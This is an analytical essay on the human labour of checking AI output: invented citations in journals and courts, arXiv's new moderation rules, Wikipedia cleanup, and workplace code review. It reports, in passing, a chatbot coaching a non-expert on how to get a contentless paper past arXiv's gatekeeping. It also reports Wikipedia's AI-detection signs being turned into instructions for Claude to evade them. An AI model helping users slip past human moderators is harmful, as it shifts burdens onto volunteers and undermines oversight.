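To find out whether a cited work exists, a checker tries the link or the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), then searches the web, then looks through the journal's archive. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, used these steps for an analysis by the journal *Nature*. A genuine reference often passes at the first step, while an invented one requires all three. Even then the result can be unclear, for instance if the reference names a regional journal in another language.

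A cited work that a checker can't find may exist under different details. People misspell names and mistype years, but AI models also combine parts of several real publications. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls the results "chimeric" references. One had the correct identifier for a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A checker who only clicks the link finds a real paper and may miss the error, so the checker also has to compare the title, authors and venue.

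Finally, a citation may correctly identify a real work that doesn't support the claim. To catch this, the checker has to read the source and judge what it shows. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers checked about 32,000 citations in medical papers this way. It found that 16.9% were inaccurate in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. In the studies that reported the figure, papers cited each reference an average of 1.56 times, so a paper with 40 references would contain about 62 citations to check. At ten minutes each, checking them would take over ten hours, more than reviewers typically spend on the whole manuscript.

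The medical papers date from 1984 to 2022, so AI can't have caused those errors. Most audits find that well under 1% of references are invented. Given how many errors the medical papers contain, unsupported claims are probably a much larger problem, and software that only checks that a cited work exists would miss all of them.

### What the RefChecker study found

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited papers accepted at three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and one computer security conference (USENIX Security). They counted a reference as likely invented if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong. They ignored ordinary slips, such as a wrong year or a variant of a name.

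They used a program called RefChecker. According to the documentation, Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, it works in four steps:

1. It extracts the references and looks them up in five databases of academic papers.
2. It flags a reference if no database contains it, if its identifier or link leads to a different paper, or if fewer than 60% of the cited authors match. The last test applies only to references with at least three authors.
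3. An AI model searches the web for a page devoted to the cited work. A mention in another paper's reference list doesn't count, because authors may have copied an invented reference from one another.
4. If the model finds such a page, the program compares the citation with it. Each flagged reference ends up as likely invented, uncertain or probably real.

Usually, fewer than 1% of references were likely invented. But papers have many references, and in 2025 about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers contained at least two likely invented ones. Some award-winning papers also contained them. Scanning one whole conference cost about four cents per paper.

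One in twenty of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted would be about 265. That is five times as many as GPTZero found, even though Russinovich and colleagues counted a paper only if it had at least two invented references. GPTZero's staff confirmed every case by hand, so they may have missed many, or RefChecker may have flagged some genuine references as invented.

Even a small rate of false alarms would matter. If the program wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine references, 2.6% of papers with 50 genuine references would get at least two false flags, about half the reported rate of one in twenty. At a rate of 0.1%, only about one such paper in 800 would. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If one badly formatted reference list causes several errors, more papers would have at least two.

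Real reference lists are messy. The documentation includes sample output for *Attention Is All You Need*, a famous AI paper published five years before ChatGPT. The output lists 55 errors across 68 references, including an author cited as "Minh-Thang Luong" where the database had "Thang Luong". A mismatch like this doesn't mean that a reference is invented, but a program has to sort through many of them to find the references that are.

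### False alarms and the people who check them

Several audits had people check what the software flagged:

| Audit | Flagged by software | Confirmed as invalid or invented | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 | 29% |
| Naddaf and Quill | 100 papers | 65 | 65% |
| İlter, first version | 939 references | 0 | 0% |
| İlter, corrected version | 326 references | 13 | 4% |

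The shares aren't directly comparable. Naddaf and Quill checked only the 100 most suspicious papers out of more than 4,000 and couldn't reach a verdict on 13 of them. In İlter's corrected audit, anything doubtful went to a person, including many blog posts and reports that databases don't cover.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, İlter claimed that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. After a reader asked about the figures, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and the rate fell to 0.14%. The extraction had garbled identifiers, so genuine references looked invented. It had also recovered no references from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 invented references.

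The corrected audit also shows that software can't yet do all the checking. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

Sixteen people on Xu's team took about a month to check their 2,530 flagged references. If they had all worked full-time, they would have spent about an hour on each reference, or three and a half hours for each one they confirmed as invalid. They probably had other work, so the real figures should be lower. The cost of four cents per paper covers only the software and leaves out this labor.

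Editors and conference organizers now do some of the work of checking citations. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find suspicious references and then checks them by hand, which she didn't do before 2025. For ICLR 2026, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for manual checks.

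A late check wastes earlier work. The organizers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found non-existent references in over 100 papers they had already accepted. Software flagged the references, and senior members of the program committee confirmed that they did not exist. ACL rejected the papers, and its executive later decided that the authors would have to resubmit in the normal way, so other reviewers may have to read the same papers.

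Not everyone thinks a paper should be rejected for an invented citation. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since the author may have only asked an AI model to format a real one. That is a fair defense of the research, but a reader who wants to follow the reference still has to work out what the author meant to cite.

### How many invented references entered the literature

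Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that the collections those papers came from would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. They measured the share of titles they couldn't match to any known work and counted the increase since AI models came into wide use as invented, without trying to judge individual references. If 1.0% of titles had gone unmatched before and 1.4% did now, for example, they would count 0.4% as invented.

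By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv were invented, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. Almost two thirds of that month's invented references came from PubMed Central, whose articles had mostly been through peer review. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), which covers arXiv's new one-year ban for unchecked AI output, wrongly describes all the invented references as appearing in preprints.

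Another audit of PubMed Central found a far lower number. Maxim Topaz and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in about one of every 277 papers from early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Tay, a librarian, puts the late-2025 rate at 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or about one per 200 papers. Zhao's estimate for August works out to about 28 per 200.

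Much of the gap probably comes from how each team counted. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. Invented references are likely to lack one, so the exclusion may have removed most of them. Zhao's method has the opposite weakness, because it also counts references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. The true number is probably between the two estimates.

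Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after publication. The sample includes only papers that a journal published, so the figure doesn't show what share of invented references journals miss. If an editor like Johnston rejected a preprint over its references and no other journal took it, it wouldn't appear in the data. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a checking tool, told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Publishers may therefore be catching more than Zhao's figure suggests, though a flag doesn't prove that a citation is invented.

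Zhao and colleagues found that the increase in invented references came mainly from papers with a few bad references among many good ones, so a checker can't look at a handful and trust the rest.

### Librarians and archivists

Readers who can't find a cited work may ask a librarian, who then has to search for something that doesn't exist. The search can be short if the citation gives a journal volume and page numbers, because the librarian can check those pages. An invented letter or government file is harder to rule out. Many archives have never cataloged every document they hold, so a missing catalog entry proves little, and an archivist may have to go through the boxes.

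Invented works can also enter the catalogs. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. A librarian's first search might then seem to confirm the reference. Law librarians face a similar problem, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent invented authorities.

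The audits count references, not requests to libraries, so they can't show how much time librarians lose. Readers probably never look up most invented references, but handling a single request for an archival document could take longer than checking a whole reference list.

### Who finds false authorities in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings. It listed 1,545 cases on June 4, 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By October 10 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor. The database grew by about five cases a day between those dates.

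Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mostly includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses false citations that nobody noticed or that the parties settled between themselves. Some of the growth in recorded cases may also come from judges and lawyers looking harder for false citations.

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check citations, since a false authority could make their client lose the case. They have to read the important decisions anyway, so they can also recognize when one is misdescribed. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI without verifying its citations, and filed a correction.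 But according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants had to check the brief again and write back to the court.

Clerks and judges also have to check citations, especially when the other side doesn't. Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote in a January ruling that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

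### Whether courts repay the checkers

Courts can order the person responsible to pay the other side's costs. A federal judge in New York ended one case as a penalty for a lawyer's false AI citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Those lawyers had first tried to collect directly and got what the judge called the "runaround".

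At an assumed $400 an hour, $39,000 would pay for about 98 hours of work. Such an award probably covers both the search for the false citations and the legal work of raising the problem with the court, so it doesn't measure checking time alone. Even so, a few minutes of careless drafting can apparently become expensive for the other side.

Other awards are smaller. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance case found false citations in three filings, barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs, and ordered payment of up to $10,000 toward the opposing lawyers' costs. At $400 an hour, this would cover at most 25 hours of work. If the work took longer, the opposing lawyers or their clients paid for the rest.

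Fines don't help the opponent in the same way, because the money normally goes to the court or the government. AFP describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. Taxpayers still pay for the time of the judge and clerks.

An opponent who wins an award may also never collect it, because many of the people responsible may be unable to pay. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Willison quotes, found in 2025 that most of the US cases in Charlotin's database came from people without a lawyer, many of whom presumably couldn't afford one.

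Even so, lawyers are more likely to be repaid than reviewers are. A court has authority over both sides, and the opposing lawyers usually have a record of their hours and an hourly rate. A journal can reject a paper or refuse to consider it again, as Johnston does, but it usually can't make an author pay for an editor's time, let alone an unpaid reviewer's.

Science also lacks an opponent with a stake in checking citations. The closest equivalent may be a miscited researcher. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, told Naddaf and Quill about an alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named the wrong journal and its DOI didn't lead to his work. Cabanac reported the error in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the paper's co-authors traced the reference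 to an AI model's suggestion.

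## Volunteer moderators of preprint servers, encyclopedias and forums

A paper with invented references often reaches a preprint server before any journal, and a volunteer moderator has to decide whether to let it through. Moderation, which means deciding whether material may appear or stay on a site, is much lighter than full review. Moderators at arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, check that a submission is on topic, contains original research and meets basic scholarly standards, but they don't give authors feedback.

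Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, calls moderators' quick screening of papers "the one look approximation to peer review" in an interview with Singh (2025). A moderator who knew the field could skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and quickly notice when an author had never read the relevant literature. AI-written papers make this first look slower for moderators, as they do for journal editors.

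One extra minute spent reading each paper that arXiv received in September 2026 would add up to about 670 hours, or a month's work for four full-time employees.

### arXiv's growing queue

The September totals in the table come from Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), except the rounded 2025 figure, which comes from Singh.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv | Average yearly growth since the row above |
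|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | about 10% |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | about 26% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | about 55% |

arXiv's September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or one for every four or five papers. In all of 2023, it handled about 30,000 tickets, or one for every seven papers, though it may not have counted them the same way. If arXiv still has the same number of moderators as in 2023, when it had 205, each moderator's share has grown from about 85 papers a month to almost 200.

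AI isn't responsible for all of this growth, since submissions had already doubled between 2016 and 2024. But they doubled again in the next two years, and arXiv's staff report more papers per author and an increase in both thin, narrow papers and dense, AI-written ones. Moderators have also become more suspicious. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates had risen and the number of papers held for closer review had risen faster.

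Smaller servers have the same problem. engrXiv (2025), which hosts engineering preprints, posted nearly 1,200 papers in 2025, up from about 640 the year before, and declined roughly half of what it received. Its volunteers therefore judged about 2,400 submissions, and it planned to recruit more volunteers.

### Four new rules in a year

Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv introduced four restrictions. Three shift some of the checking or sorting to others, while the fourth, a ban, adds work for arXiv itself.

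| Start | Rule | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science surveys and position papers need prior acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference | Peer reviewers |
| January 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author in their field | Endorsers |
| May 2026 | Authors who plainly didn't check their AI output get a one-year ban | Moderators and section chairs, who judge each case |
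| October 2026 | Each person may submit two new papers a month | Submitters, who choose what to send |

arXiv announced the first rule in *Attention Authors* (2025). Surveys summarize existing research and position papers argue for an opinion, so an AI model can write a passable one without any new results. The rule spares moderators from judging them, but peer reviewers have to read them first.

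Before the second rule, a new author could usually qualify with an email address from a university or research institute. Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicize a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content and recommended arXiv. When he asked whether his lack of expertise would matter, it told him to register with an institutional email address. Jones (2026) reports that such an address stopped being enough on January 21, 2026, though people who have already posted in the same section are exempt.

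An endorser who knows the author can easily vouch for them, but somebody outside academia may not know anyone to ask. *Open Letter* (2026) describes an independent researcher who told arXiv that the endorsement requirement had an unequal impact, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. The researcher had also proposed a provisional route with internal review, which would have been fairer to outsiders but given the work of checking back to arXiv.

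### Banning authors who didn't check

The ban applies only when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check what an AI model wrote. Thomas Dietterich, who announced it, gave the examples of invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note that a table held placeholder data for the author to replace. A moderator documents the problem and the section chair confirms it before arXiv imposes the penalty, according to techyes (2026), and authors can appeal.

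After the year ends, some authors can submit only work that has passed peer review. Sigurðsson says that arXiv typically lifts this condition after three such papers. He also describes cases where strangers listed a whole research collaboration on a paper without telling its members, so arXiv can't simply ban everyone on the author list.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. He told Times Higher Education that judging each case and answering appeals would be onerous, because thousands of papers a year probably contain invented references. If arXiv punishes only a few of these authors, the rest have little reason to change. If 3,000 papers a year broke the rule and each took an hour to handle, including appeals, the work would take 3,000 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs.

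Those hours could still be well spent if the banned authors would otherwise have sent many more papers. Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Banning one of them saves far more work than banning someone who submits once a year.

### Two papers a month

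The October 2026 limit also targets those authors. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to cause trouble, and moderators restricted them individually. The new limit applies to everyone in all subjects. Rejected papers count toward it, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes on the social network Mastodon, but papers that a co-author submits don't. An older limit of three papers under consideration at once still applies.

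Dietterich's main argument for the limit is fairness, because careful authors' papers can wait days or weeks while moderators deal with the flood of submissions. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap until arXiv has better moderation tools and a clearer idea of good practice for authors who use AI.

Avasthi (2026) objects that if a small share of authors cause the problem, arXiv should restrict only them. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis, now has to hold one back. If a moderator wrongly rejects a paper, it still uses up half of the author's allowance for that month. A paper mill, a business that sells authorship of dubious papers, can rotate the people who submit them. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to do the same for legitimate papers.

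Rotating submitters does take paper mills some effort. A mill with 20 papers a month needs ten submitters, and since January each new one also needs an endorsement. A laboratory with three papers and several established authors can easily ask a colleague to submit one. The limit therefore probably harms most research groups less than Avasthi fears, but it is harder on people who work alone.

More fundamentally, Avasthi objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can work. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Avasthi would rather have software check papers for coherence and supporting data. arXiv also wants better tools, but Sigurðsson says they take a lot of work to test and install, and soon become outdated because AI models improve and users adapt.

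The limit hasn't visibly reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September, roughly the average monthly growth over the previous year.

One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total number of submissions is a poor measure of its success. If 30,000 people each sent one paper and 1,000 each sent ten, the limit would cut the total from 40,000 to 32,000, assuming nobody evaded it, but growth in the first group could hide part of that drop. Moderators could also have less work with the same total if better papers replaced the worst ones. The number of papers on hold or the hours moderators work would be more informative.

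### How Wikipedia's editors find AI text

Wikipedia's volunteers mostly check material after it is published, because readers can edit most articles directly. In late 2023, several editors of the English edition founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair AI-written text. Early on, they found a long, detailed article about an Ottoman fortress that had never existed.

Editors share what they learn on a page called *Signs of AI writing*. It lists habits such as inflated claims about a subject's importance, along with stronger evidence, such as web links that contain a chatbot's tracking code. No stylistic habit is proof on its own, because AI models learned these habits from people. The list can also help people who post AI text avoid detection. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen turned it into instructions for the AI model Claude to avoid these habits.

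Deleting an article normally involves a discussion that lasts about a week. In August 2025 the editors adopted a faster rule for AI-written pages that nobody had reviewed. An administrator can delete such a page at once if it contains one of these signs:

1. Text addressed to the person who gave the prompt, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article".
2. References that don't exist, such as books with impossible identification numbers.
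3. References that have nothing to do with the subject.

Like arXiv's ban, the deletion rule applies when the author has failed to check the text, which an administrator can often confirm in minutes. Both rules miss polished text whose errors are harder to see. The deletion rule also helps little when somebody adds three AI-written paragraphs to a good article, because an editor then has to compare versions, look up the sources and decide what to keep.

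In March 2026 the English edition went further and banned using AI models to generate or rewrite articles. It made exceptions for translation and for basic corrections to an editor's own writing, but a person still has to check both. The ban gives editors firmer grounds for removing AI text, though they still have to recognize it.

The best-known count of affected articles predates these rules. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran detection software on new articles from August 2024, and it flagged about 5% of those in English. They had set the software to flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT. If it was equally accurate on new human-written articles, roughly one in five flagged articles was a false alarm, and an editor who deleted them all would remove quite a few people's honest work. On the same assumption, the true share of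 AI-written articles was at least 4%, and it could be higher because the software also misses some AI text. The figure is also over two years old.

### Uncertainty on Reddit and Stack Overflow

Forum moderators have less evidence to check, since a short post may contain no references. For *"There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing"*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI-written posts. The moderators had no reliable detector, so they relied on clues such as tone or a sudden change in a user's style. They found this slow and knew it was inaccurate. Clear community norms helped somewhat, presumably because some people follow a rule even when nobody can enforce it.

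The interviews describe how the work changed but don't measure how many hours it takes or how often moderators remove a post written by a human. The communities had all chosen to restrict AI, so their moderators were probably more bothered by it than most.

Moderators at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT in early December 2022, within a week of its release. Users were posting thousands of these answers. Many looked good but were wrong, and someone who knew the subject had to read each one closely. The moderators wrote that this had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure". The site also went through a dispute over wrongful removals.

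In May 2023 the company that runs the site told moderators to stop removing most suspected AI answers and suspending the users who posted them. It argued that detectors were unreliable and that moderators were driving away innocent contributors. Many moderators replied that they didn't rely on detectors alone, and in June they and other volunteers went on strike. In August the two sides agreed on standards of evidence under which moderators could again act on suspected AI answers.

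Neither side could prove its case, because nobody knew for certain who had written each answer. The company had an interest in keeping contributors, and the moderators were defending their own judgments. A moderator who wants to avoid wrongful removals can instead check whether an answer is correct. This is fairer to its author but requires the slow work that the ban was supposed to avoid.

### What volunteer moderation is worth

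*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimates that Reddit's volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, or about 170,000 hours a year. The estimate is based on moderators' private activity logs and a statistical model. At roughly $20 an hour, the typical US price for comparable commercial moderation, this work is worth $3.4 million a year.

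The estimate is a minimum because the logs record actions, such as removing a post, but not all the reading and discussion around them. If a moderator studies a suspicious post for ten minutes and then leaves it up, the logs may not show that work. This makes the method particularly unsuited to measuring the work of moderating AI text, much of which is deciding whether to act. The estimate also predates ChatGPT.

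arXiv's moderators have advanced degrees, so $20 an hour would be too low a wage to value their time. At $69.25 an hour, the academic wage that Aczel and colleagues used to value peer review, one extra minute of moderation per paper in September 2026 would have been worth about $47,000.

### Whether chosen work can be an imposed cost

Volunteers who moderate arXiv or edit Wikipedia can quit whenever they like. AI users might therefore seem to impose no burden on them, since anyone who found the work too unpleasant would stop.

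Volunteers can lose a lot before they quit. Suppose a moderator gets 10 units of satisfaction a week from serving the field and reading new research, and the effort is a burden of 6 units. If slop raises the burden to 9, the moderator stays but loses three quarters of the net benefit. The moderator leaves only when the burden exceeds 10. In both cases, the moderator bears a loss they never agreed to.

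The objection is stronger for people who volunteered because of AI. The founders of WikiProject AI Cleanup knew what they were taking on, and some editors may enjoy the work, though they might have preferred to spend that time writing articles. The objection applies less to a moderator who joined arXiv in 2015 to read new papers in their own field, because the job has changed since then.

If the burden has grown this much, some volunteers are probably leaving. The Stack Overflow strike is only partial evidence of that, because the moderators stopped working when the company forbade them to remove AI answers, not because they had too many to remove. They were willing to do the work until they thought it no longer protected the site.

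Falling participation is also hard to interpret. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to it. Many people had probably started asking ChatGPT instead. Volunteers who left during that time may have done so because they had too much low-quality AI text to read, or because there were too few interesting questions to answer.

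arXiv could run a better test with its own records. If AI-written papers are driving volunteers away, moderators of its AI category, where submissions grew more than sixfold, should have resigned or cut their hours more often than moderators in fields that grew slowly.

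## Paid checking at work

An employee who checks AI output gets a salary, unlike an arXiv moderator, but the checking may still take unpaid time or fall to a colleague. Suppose an analyst uses AI to draft a report in one hour instead of six, and a proper check takes three hours. If the analyst checks it during working hours, the employer pays for the check and still saves two hours. If a manager has already assigned other work for the five saved hours, the analyst may do the check in the evening for no extra pay. If the analyst skips it, a colleague who receives the report may need more than three hours to check it, because they know the material less well. The company could record the same five-hour saving in all three cases.

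### How much saved time goes back into checking

The survey that Achim cites on checking time covered 637 scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that these scientists said AI saved them an average of just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

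For someone who saves seven hours, a tenth is about 40 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. The two percentages imply that these scientists spend an average of at least 16% of the time they save on checks. The average could be much higher, since "more than a quarter" has no upper limit. The share also varies by field. Codreanu points out that formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, while a predicted protein function needs a laboratory test.

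The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. Google, which sells AI, ran it with Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of how scientists use its own product, ChatGPT, examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked other outputs outside the chat, for example by rerunning an analysis or opening a cited paper, which the messages would not show.

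Surveys of office workers suggest that checking uses up more of the savings. Slashdot's *AI's Productivity Boost?* describes one published by the software vendor Foxit, covering 1,000 desk workers and 400 executives in the US and UK. The executives said AI saved them about 4.6 hours a week but they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes verifying the results, which leaves 16 minutes. In another survey, described in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, workers saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six on "botsitting", which includes checking, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Paul Leonardi, a professor of technology management who co-wrote the study, says most people don't realize how much time this takes.

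Subtracting checking time from reported savings is only valid if people reported their savings before allowing for checks. If an executive had already allowed for them, the net saving is 4.6 hours, and the 16-minute figure subtracts the checking time twice. People also have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

### What METR found with a stopwatch

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reduced this problem by comparing how long developers took on tasks with and without AI. It randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI, and the recorded times included any checking the developers did. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its time savings by about 40 percentage points.

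People still cite this result as if it were current. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, May 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses it to argue that AI imposes a "verification tax", and attributes the slowdown largely to prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. More than two months earlier, METR had published newer results that point the other way.

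METR (2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Neither estimate rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

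By late 2026, METR was comparing AI models with each other. Participants in its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Running the script shows how fast it is, so the pilot provides little evidence about work that is hard to check.

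METR also asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI helped them. At the median, they said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) suspects that even the estimates of value are too high, partly because its own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, gave the lowest estimates. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as making a dashboard for their data, and somebody may have to check those extra outputs too.

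### Code review inside companies

A developer's time savings don't include the time that reviewers spend on the resulting code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied both using records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for analyzing the work of engineering teams. Because companies adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare those that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet.

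After companies adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the companies didn't close significantly more tasks and projects, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review had become a bottleneck.

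The increase in comments and revisions suggests that reviewers were doing more work, though some of the longer review time may have been waiting. If there are 23% more pull requests and each takes 10% more of a reviewer's time, total review time rises by about 35%. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, so existing staff probably did most of the extra work, either by dropping other tasks or by working longer. The estimate for engineers is imprecise, though, and some companies could have hired more reviewers.

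A company can also have people review fewer changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that ordered its developers to double their output. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company also began approving some changes automatically.

People may still have reviewed more changes than before. If a team went from 100 pull requests a month to 200, the number with a human review would rise from 89 to 136, and the number without one from 11 to 64. The study also found that the remaining human reviews became thinner.

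The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Much of the earlier human review may have caught few problems. But developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

### Work passed to colleagues

Poor AI-made work also reaches employees who aren't formal reviewers. In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, the workplace coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab called such material "workslop". They surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% of whom said they had received some in the previous month. Recipients estimated that each instance took them an average of almost two hours to deal with.

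JetBrains, which makes programming tools, later surveyed its own staff. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) report that 55% of the 299 people who answered the question had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. Handling it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to have handled such material (73%, compared with 50% of other respondents) but reported no more benefit from it.

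Technical staff who used coding agents reported a median saving of ten hours in the previous week. That question covered only the respondent's own tool, so someone could report saving ten hours while adding two hours to a team lead's work. The reported savings are still much larger than the reported time lost, and the company as a whole may well gain time. But a team lead who receives material from eight people could lose time overall.

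Only about 16% of JetBrains employees took the survey, and they could only guess which material AI had produced. Team leads also have to read what their colleagues write by hand, so not all of the 1.6 hours is extra work.

Checking can also make each hour of work more tiring, which a count of hours doesn't measure. Among technical users of coding agents at JetBrains, 31% said the agents increased their mental load, while 51% said they reduced it. One wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". If an employer pays the same salary for a more exhausting day, the employee bears the extra strain, at least until people ask for more money or leave.

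### Contract workers who rate AI answers

While developing and testing a model, AI companies also pay people to check sample answers. These raters compare answers, score them against written guidelines, look up facts and sometimes write corrections. They often work for a contractor rather than the AI company.

The Guardian described the paid checking of Google's AI outputs in *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025). The raters worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", who were supposed to have specialist knowledge. One rater said the time limit for each task soon fell from 30 minutes to 15, during which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many measures of quality and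 don't directly affect its models.

At $16 an hour, a rater earns $4 for the 15 minutes allowed. A rater who needs 40 minutes has to submit a less careful rating or, if the contractor pays only for the allotted time, work 25 minutes for free. A less careful rating leaves some of the checking to whoever relies on it. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers, so its account may not be typical of the industry. Pay and time limits may also have changed since.

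### Signing off without checking

A review is nominal when the person approving an output lacks the time, information or authority to catch its errors. For example, an insurance employee who has an hour to approve 60 AI-written decisions gets one minute for each. Even with more time, an employee who sees only an AI summary of each claim couldn't notice that the summary had left out a medical report.

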